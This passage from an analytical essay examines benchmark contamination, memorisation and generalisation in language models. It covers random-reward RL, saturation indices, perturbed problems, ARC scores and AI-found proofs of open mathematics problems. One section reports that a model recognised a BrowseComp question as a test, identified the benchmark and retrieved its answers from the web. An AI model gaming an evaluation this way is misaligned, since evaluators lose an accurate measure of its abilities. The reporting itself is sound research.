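- −*μ* if *r* > 1.2,

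where *μ* is a positive number. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 gets pushed back whenever it leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so overall it goes nowhere. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Training pushes it back up if it falls below 0.68, but nothing pushes it down. Over many rounds, tokens that were already likely become more so. If the model has memorised a solution, its tokens are likely from the start.

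This mechanism should work for any answer the model is confident about, whether it remembered the answer or worked it out. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they have no words to interpret and their answers run to many decimal places. Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses because the model almost never got an answer exactly right. New competition problems would have made a better comparison. Rulin Shao and colleagues, whose experiment Wu and colleagues repeated, think that random rewards bring out useful habits the model already has, such as writing solutions as computer code. The arithmetic experiment doesn't rule this out for MATH-500.

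Much of the apparent gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B learning to handle the standard chat format, which it had not seen in its earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored lower when the researchers put questions in that format. Reinforcement learning mostly raised its score to what it could already achieve without the format. A researcher who measured the starting score only in the chat format would have mistaken this rise for an improvement in mathematics.

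There is very strong evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500, and moderate evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect of random rewards. Qwen was still better at mathematics than Llama. When trained with correct rewards on the new arithmetic problems, it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model, and Llama did not. Someone who used the contaminated test to choose between the two for mathematics would have been right to prefer Qwen, but the test would have misled anyone choosing a training method, because it made worthless feedback look useful.

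### Answers found during the test

These leaks all happened in training, but a model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. While working on one question, the model identified it as a likely test question, worked out which benchmark it came from, and obtained the answers from material on the public web. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

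The model had not memorised the answers, so searching its training data would not have revealed the problem, and filtering that data could not have prevented it. A person reading the model's record of its work could see what had happened, which is rarely possible with memorised answers.

In a version of the test where several copies of the model worked together, Anthropic found 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. The company blocked the pages that revealed the answers and reran those questions, and the model still got eight of them right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, or by three questions out of 1,266. Defenders of memorisation would predict a small drop like this for a strong model, but the same behaviour could have raised its score much more on a harder benchmark.

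A benchmark can also become contaminated after a model's training has ended. Anyone who posts the answers online, even to discuss them, makes them available to every model that can search for them. Developers can block known pages, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic's first check missed some cases that a later one caught.

### Public and private benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They conclude that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark from saturation. Keeping test questions secret should help if leaks are the main problem, but the study did not measure contamination, so it doesn't show that contamination hardly matters.

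A benchmark is saturated, in their sense, when the best models score so nearly the same that nobody can reliably tell them apart. They take the scores of the top five models and compare the gap between the first, *s*₁, and the fifth, *s*₅, with the gap that chance could produce:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*, where *SE* = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

and *n* is the number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the top five are level and approaches 0 as they spread out. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That gives *SE* = 3.4 points, *R* = 0.30 and an index of 0.92, which counts as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

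Leaks could push this index in either direction. If every developer's model has memorised the test, they will all score close to 100% and the benchmark will look saturated. If five models are equally good and only one has seen the answers, that model will score higher and the benchmark will look as if it distinguishes between them well. Models can also reach similar scores without any leak, because they have all mastered the task or all got stuck at the same point. LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%.

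The comparison also rests on only 4 private benchmarks, against 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anything from 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues write that their result rejects the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but with so few private benchmarks they could have missed a very large difference. They also compared the benchmarks at one point in time and did not track how quickly each one saturated.

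The amount of saturation depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of *n*, the number of questions. Statisticians would normally divide by *n* itself. Akhtar and colleagues use the root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results, but this treats the 500 questions of MATH-500 as if there were only 22. Using all 500 would give it an index of 0.14, which counts as low. The researchers found that this choice made little difference to the order of the benchmarks, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category. Their result on age is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend is not statistically significant.

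The study does support the more modest claim that a secret test can stop being useful for reasons other than leaked answers. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any test that keeps the same form. The MuSR experiments show how this could happen. Models gained 10 points or more on puzzles they had never seen by practising on others of the same type, which is possible even when the test itself is secret.

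To measure how much keeping questions private protects a score, researchers would need to compare one model's results on public and private questions that the same people wrote at the same time. A gap would suggest recall, but the lack of one would not rule out practice on similar questions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, practised on all the public puzzles for the first ARC-AGI test, but not on the ones used to score it. Anthropic first stated that the model had trained only on the public training puzzles. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025), the company said that it had also used the public test puzzles, and that all the scores it reported came from a semi-private set on which the model had not trained.

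## Whether success survives altered and unfamiliar problems

A private test works only while somebody continues to write new questions and keep them secret. Researchers can also alter public questions. If they change only the names, numbers or format, the method for solving the question stays the same, and a model that has learned it should do as well as before. If the model's score falls, people usually conclude that it had memorised the original.

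Chollet said the models of 2024 could decode Caesar ciphers with common shifts but failed at uncommon ones. This is about as clean a test as there is of whether success survives a change to the problem, because shifting each letter by nine places takes longer than shifting it by three but requires no new idea.

For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple changed the names and numbers in GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. When they added a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't, accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and by 17 points even for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

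The smaller drops are better evidence of recall, although some of the new numbers may simply have made the arithmetic harder. The larger drops probably have another cause. Suppose Ana picks 40 apples in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and five of them are small. A pupil asked for the total may subtract the five and answer 65, because school problems rarely mention anything that doesn't matter. The pupil could make this mistake without having seen the original problem.

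Researchers can account for differences in difficulty by comparing people's scores on both versions of a test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, so the newer problems were probably easier. But the models they tested did worse on them. Contamination is a likely reason, because the 2024 problems had been public for longer.

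LINGOLY-TOO, a 2025 benchmark, uses puzzles from linguistics olympiads, in which contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. It disguises each language by swapping letters consistently, so a model can still work out the grammar but gets no help from anything it has read in that language. Models did better on average with the original spelling. This shows that they were using outside knowledge, but not that they had memorised the puzzles, because a person who spoke the language would also do better with the original spelling.

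### Removing the right answer

In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions in which "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option and became the right choice. A model that relies on a remembered answer won't find it among the options. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%, and several large, widely used models did worse than random guessing.

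This alteration makes the questions harder even for a solver that doesn't rely on memory. Suppose there are four options, and the solver recognises any given wrong answer as wrong 90% of the time. On the original question, it only has to pick the answer that looks best. On the altered one, it has to reject all three wrong answers, which happens only 73% of the time if the judgements are independent. Scores below chance suggest that some models were avoiding the "none" option, which is a different fault from relying on memory.

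Comparing public and private questions is more informative, because the change made both harder. Before the change, models did slightly better on a private set of questions than on the public benchmark MMLU, so their original scores did not suggest contamination. After the change, their scores fell more on MMLU. Recall might explain the extra drop, though the two sets also differ in content. A model's size did not predict well how far its score fell, but scores fell substantially less for recent models trained for reasoning. So this weakness was already shrinking among the models tested, and not just because they were larger.

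### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues made puzzles larger instead of rewording them. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. In all four, a program checked every move.

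In "The Illusion of Thinking", the accuracy of all the reasoning models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to near zero once the puzzles were large enough. Claude solved almost all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks but almost none with eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made no real difference. In River Crossing, most models failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

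The best-known reply to the Apple researchers is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi but cut their answers short instead of writing out thousands of moves, in one case "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most.

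In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and all towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that most failures did not come from running out of space, because with eight disks the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, slightly earlier than before, when the temperature was set to zero to remove randomness.

A small, constant chance of error at each move, which Douglas and Bricken had suggested as the reason models fail on long tasks, doesn't explain the collapse either. If a model solves 98% of 31-move towers and is equally reliable at every move, it should solve about 85% of 255-move towers. Even if it solved only 90% of the 31-move towers, it should solve 42% of the 255-move towers. Each move must have become harder as the towers grew, perhaps because the model failed to track the disks' positions.

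Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did very well in the few trials Lawsen could afford. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall. The result does show that a model can know the method and still fail to write out the moves. Someone who wants the puzzle solved can run the program and doesn't need the model to list the moves.

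*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) later reported that models solved River Crossing puzzles with over 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of around eight disks. These large crossings are easier than the small one that the models in Apple's study failed. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, so every actor stays with their own agent. This routine does not work for three pairs with a boat for two. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models they tested had seen few examples of that puzzle.

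Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have this problem, but he gave no test results and said it would be interesting to revisit the old results. He is probably right about the best current models, since they can plan and carry out long sequences of moves in unfamiliar games. It is still unclear whether they would reliably follow an algorithm they had just been given, which is what Linzen wants from them.

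### Right answers from shortcuts

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for failures that can't be detected by checking answers alone. The researchers gave models ARC-style visual analogy puzzles and asked for both the solution and the rule in words. When the grids were written out as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied more often than people's on what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For instance, if the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, a model might instead keep the shape with the highest colour number, which gives the right answer only when that shape is also the largest.

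When the models were given the puzzles as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, although they often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it. Accuracy can therefore overstate a model's understanding in one format and understate it in another.

Asking a model for its rule may not reveal the rule it used. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the text a model writes doesn't necessarily reflect what is going on inside it, and that applies to stated rules too. A model might use the intended rule but describe it badly, or describe the intended rule after using a shortcut. The next step is to alter the puzzles so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) likewise proposes using controlled variations of ARC puzzles to see whether a model carries an abstraction from one puzzle to another.

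### Forecasts about ARC

In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% on ARC within a year would mean that language models were on track to general intelligence. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach that score. He added that the method would matter, because he would still count practice on millions of similar puzzles as memorisation.

The best language-model approach at the time, by Jack Cole, scored about 35% with a small model. Cole trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it further on each test puzzle as it came up. Without the second step, Chollet said, the score was 1% or 2%. Even millions of practice puzzles were therefore not enough on their own. A later system, CompressARC, starts with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it only on the puzzle it has to solve, so its answers can't come from memory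 of other puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reported that it solved 20% of a set of puzzles from the first ARC test.

OpenAI's o3 contradicted Chollet's forecast six months later, in December 2024. It scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to Chollet's announcement, which Willison quoted. Chollet had put average human performance at about 85%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but there were far fewer of these than the millions he had warned about. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Chollet credited o3's success to adapting during the test, not to scale. He may be right, but o3 is still a language model.

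The table shows how scores developed on the three versions of the test. Most of them come from ARC Prize's list of results.

| Model | Date | ARC-1 | ARC-2 | ARC-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – |
| o3 | December 2024 | 75.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
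| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published a year later, found that every kind of system scored 2.5 to 3 times lower on it than on ARC-1, and took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining known rules. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2% on ARC-2.

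In December 2025, before most of this progress, ARC Prize warned that the private puzzles were so similar to the public ones that a model could do well on them by absorbing a lot of public ARC data. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but nobody had mentioned ARC to the model or told it that the numbers stood for colours. ARC Prize believed that such familiarity was helping models but could not tell how much, or whether developers had intended it.

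### A game without instructions

ARC-3 came out in March 2026 and was meant to be much less familiar. Its problems are small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, but no leading model scored even 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%. In the same month, OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.3% on ARC-2, as listed in There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*.

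ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the two models' logs and found that they sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris. This is what a failure of Kambhampati's approximate retrieval would look like, since the models recalled something similar and kept relying on it when it didn't fit.

In a February 2026 post quoted by a Hacker News commenter, Chollet predicted that models would master ARC-3 in "about one year", and faster if the big companies aimed for it. OpenAI took just over five months from the benchmark's release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, because the result depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote from one turn to the next, and scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's harness, which also preserves the model's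 hidden reasoning between turns, it scored 99.9%.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounts the higher figure because of this gap. But the harness let the model keep its own earlier thoughts, as a human player does, and supplied no knowledge of the games, so 99.9% seems a fair measure of what the model can do with that memory. The objection is stronger against comparisons with older models. A commenter in the same discussion of GPT-6 Astra quoted an estimate that GPT-5.6 would have scored about 30% with the newer harness instead of 7.8%. Even on that estimate, a rise from about 30% to nearly 100% in eight weeks is very large.

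Astra also used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes help explain the result. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. This looks more like building a model of an unfamiliar game than recognising a familiar one. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that multiple reports suggest a genuine advance, and that the key unknown is how robust this ability to build symbolic models is.

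In its account, ARC Prize does not say how much Astra had practised on similar games. Public examples had been available for months, and Chollet thought companies had directly targeted ARC-2. The scored games were not public, so Astra can't have succeeded by remembering solutions, but it may have learned from practice how to approach such games.

### Better generalisation or wider coverage

Each time researchers have exposed a failure, later models have mostly overcome it. This could be because models are getting better at handling unfamiliar problems, or because developers read about each failure and train for it. We can't tell which from the number of repaired failures, since it would keep growing either way.

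How quickly models improve on each new test is a little more informative. They took about five years to master ARC-1, around 15 months to reach nearly 90% on ARC-2 and less than six months to master ARC-3. We would expect this speed-up if models were becoming more general, but companies have also spent far more on training, and ARC had become famous enough to be worth targeting.

The rows for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small favour wider coverage as the explanation, at least for those models. Both score around 80% on ARC-2 but fail almost completely on ARC-3, six to nine weeks after GPT-6 had mastered it. Inferring a general ability to adapt from their ARC-2 scores would have led to badly wrong predictions about ARC-3. Part of the gap may come from the harness and the need to remember a long game, so it isn't a pure measure of how well they deal with novelty.

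Low scores on a newly launched benchmark are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem. ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for current AI. If its designers tried a hundred kinds of puzzle and models could already solve 95 of them, the benchmark would include only the other five. Its scores would leave out the 95, which might show that the models generalise well.

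A fairer test would use new kinds of puzzle, designed by people who had never tried them on a model. The designers would check that untrained people could solve the puzzles, then give them to several generations of models that had all finished training before the puzzles existed, using the same harness for each. If the newer models did much better, the gain could not come from developers fixing a known failure, because nobody had seen models fail on these puzzles when the newer ones were trained. If the newer models did better only on puzzles that resembled earlier benchmarks, the more likely explanation would be that their training data covered more kinds of problem.

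Researchers could also test whether a single repair helps with other kinds of tasks. They could train one copy of a model on games like those in ARC-3 and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then test both on tasks that need exploration but involve no grids or games, such as learning how undocumented software works. If the first copy improved only at games, the repair would be narrow. If it also improved at the software tasks, it would have learned something more general from practising on the benchmark, and it would matter much less that developers had targeted the benchmark.

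## What solutions to open research problems show

Nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem. Companies can train models on games like those in the ARC tests, but before May 2026 the unit distance problem had no solution that could appear in training data, whether copied or reworded. Open problems are therefore the cleanest test of the strongest claim about memorisation, that language models only repeat stored answers. They test weaker claims less well, because the training data contains the theorems, techniques and failed attempts that a solution would draw on.

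### Points at distance one

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, each point has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, with four along the grid lines and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1 and there are about 6*n* pairs. Choosing better distances as *n* grows gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. That exponent slowly approaches 1, and Erdős conjectured that the same would happen with any arrangement.

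OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. The model's arrangements give at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small at first, since *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points, but these arrangements eventually overtake Erdős's grids because the grids' exponent falls towards 1 and theirs does not.

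The 12 neighbours at distance 5 come from the factorisation 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries, and used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they were relevant to distances in the plane. The mathematician Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when asked whether the proof had taught people something new about the problem.

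People checked this proof by reading it. Nine mathematicians wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model had not used the proof checker Lean while it worked, because people don't use it when they reason either.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes over time. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this could happen. If a speed *v* grows at the rate *v*² and starts at 1, then *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 after half a second, 10 after 0.9 seconds and infinite after one second. Friction inside a fluid counteracts such growth, but nobody knew whether it always prevents a blow-up.

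On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the core of the proof in roughly 88 hours, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主发表公开信* (2026). OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. People then only have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they meant to prove.

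It is harder to say what was new in the method, because people dispute where it came from. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a blow-up he had found with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, also with an outside force, but for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Live Science reported that month that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, points out that Buckmaster in turn gave a lot of credit to earlier ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

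If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI knew which approach to try, and that is a large part of solving a problem. The agents would still have had to get from a fluid without friction to one with friction, so they could not have just copied a finished proof. But even when a problem is open, unpublished ideas about it can reach a company through rumours or through what researchers type into its products, and outsiders have no way to check whether this happened.

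### Equations that nearly all fit

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of equations like these:

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3, *x*₂ − *x*₃ = 5, *x*₁ − *x*₃ = 1 (mod 7).

Here "mod 7" means that numbers wrap round after 6, as hours on a clock wrap round after 12. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy. Setting *x*₃ to 0 makes *x*₂ equal 5 and *x*₁ equal 8, which wraps round to 1, and all the equations hold. But if only 99% of the equations can hold at once, this method fails, because one bad equation spoils every value that follows from it. The conjecture is that, with a large enough number in place of 7, even finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Many results about the limits of approximation depend on this conjecture.

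To prove such a statement, researchers usually turn a problem known to be hard into a system of equations. They write each possible answer in a very repetitive code, so that checking a few entries will expose a false answer. Earlier attempts used the Hadamard code and the Long Code. For a three-bit message, the Hadamard code uses 8 entries to record whether the sum of each subset of the bits is odd or even. The Long Code uses 256 entries to record the value of every possible yes-or-no function of the message.

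OpenAI published a proof in October 2026. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read it that night and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), whose author is married to Moshkovitz, quotes her first impressions. A noise test checks whether an entry stays the same after a small random change to its position in the code. The ordinary Hadamard code does badly on this test when messages are long, since changing a few members of a subset is about as likely as not to turn an odd sum into an even one.

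Moshkovitz then spent weeks on the proof with Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and other specialists. In a talk abstract reproduced in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), Moshkovitz calls the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". So the new code was related to a familiar one, although an expert hadn't recognised it at first. Moshkovitz also suspected that there might be another proof that uses a more natural code, which suggests that the model did not take the route a specialist would have expected.

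Lean had accepted this proof before people understood it. When OpenAI released it with 371 other results, only some of which had Lean versions, hardly anybody understood any of them. Specialists had also been working on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

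### The cheapest network

Suppose an electricity company wants to connect a group of towns as cheaply as possible. It can go through the possible cables from cheapest to most expensive, building each one unless the towns at its ends are already connected. The resulting network is called a minimum spanning tree. This method always works, but sorting *m* cables takes about *m* log *m* steps, and computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to *m*.

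*Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites attempts at the minimum spanning tree problem going back to Otakar Borůvka in 1926. They include a linear-time algorithm that relies on random choices and one by Bernard Chazelle from 2000 that avoids them but is very slightly slower. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), posted the same month, cites the result.

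In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for this problem and proved that no method based on comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they didn't know how fast it was. If any such method runs in linear time, theirs does too. So a linear-time algorithm had been in print for 24 years and was presumably in the training data. Nobody had proved that it was linear, so a model could have recalled the algorithm but not that proof.

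### Overlooked solutions and known ingredients

Sometimes a model appears to solve an open problem when it has only found a solution that people overlooked. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions. Bloom listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and he hadn't heard of these. Weil deleted the post. The searches were useful, but GPT-5 hadn't worked out the solutions itself.

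A famous problem is much less likely to have an overlooked solution already in print. Noga Alon, a leading specialist, told OpenAI that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about unit distances, and Erdős had offered $500 for an answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*. If a solution had been published, somebody would almost certainly have claimed the money. The risk is greater with obscure problems, and authors have to check for earlier solutions themselves. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), whose authors developed their main ideas in discussion with GPT-6 Astra, states that they verified the originality of the content as well as its correctness.

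A model can also rediscover what people already know. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. The matches could come from memory or from search, but the improvements can't be memorised answers unless somebody had published them where the mathematicians didn't look.

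Even if no solution had been published, the methods needed to find one may have been. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* acknowledges that the unit distance model used strategies that mathematicians had already explored and written about. Its contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. The article says that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

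That reply seems right, because knowing the tools is different from having seen the problem or its answer. These results refute the claim that models only repeat stored answers. They don't refute Kambhampati's looser idea that models do approximate retrieval, but if that idea covers these proofs, it also covers most of what mathematicians do.

It is still hard to tell how much the proofs differ from what the models saw in training. The unit distance proof extends a known construction with tools from another field, while the Unique Games proof needed a code that specialists had not seen before. Outsiders also can't check the model's original working on unit distances for borrowed steps. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI instead released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

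### The attempts nobody sees

A model that can check its answers, or have somebody else check them, can afford to be wrong most of the time. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. A checker discards the failed attempts, so the public sees only the correct proof. Someone who asks the same model the same question once, without a checker, has a 99% chance of getting a wrong answer.

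Companies also choose which problems to report. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as putting the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. The unit distance problem likewise came from a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI had used to evaluate the model. OpenAI measured how often its models could solve that problem with different amounts of computation, but only after one of them had solved it.

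Occasionally a failure shows up indirectly. Aaronson was surprised that the 372 results in October did not include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about quantum computers, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. About a month later, in early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof found with an unreleased Claude model.

Reporting only successes greatly affects estimates of how reliable a model is, but it gives little support to the claim that models only recite. Discarding failures can't produce a proof that the model has no real chance of finding. If the chance were one in a trillion per attempt, a million attempts would almost certainly all fail. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes solved research problems as an "existence proof". Epoch's collection of open problems, sorted by how significant mathematicians think they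 are, should help with questions that isolated successes can't answer, because anyone can count the failures when the list is fixed before models try it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers based a different argument on the number of successes. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, Gowers (2026) reasoned that models were probably not better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have led to a flood of results. Gowers warned that the post might soon be out of date. OpenAI published its 372 results two months later, and this argument at least has lost most of its force.

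### The medallists' letter

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter on 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Within a week it had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

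The medallists write that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, and they don't accuse the models of memorising. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a reliable sign of new insight, which others then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Companies that rush to announce solutions leave no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite the earlier work they draw on.

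This is partly the issue of construct validity again, with famous problems in place of exam questions. The complaint about citations also matters for memorisation, because nobody can say how much of a proof the model took from existing work unless somebody traces where each idea came from.

Gowers agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that some mathematicians want understanding mainly as a means of solving problems. Gowers had early access to some of OpenAI's models but has never taken payment from the company. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, writing in Proofs and Prompts, expects the letter to age badly. Nguyen points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and that a community can work to understand a machine's proof as it does with these.

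Both replies are about the purpose of mathematics, and neither refutes the medallists' point about measurement. A solved problem shows that a system can produce a correct proof, but finding out whether the proof contains a new idea takes months of work by people like Moshkovitz.

### The parts no one checked

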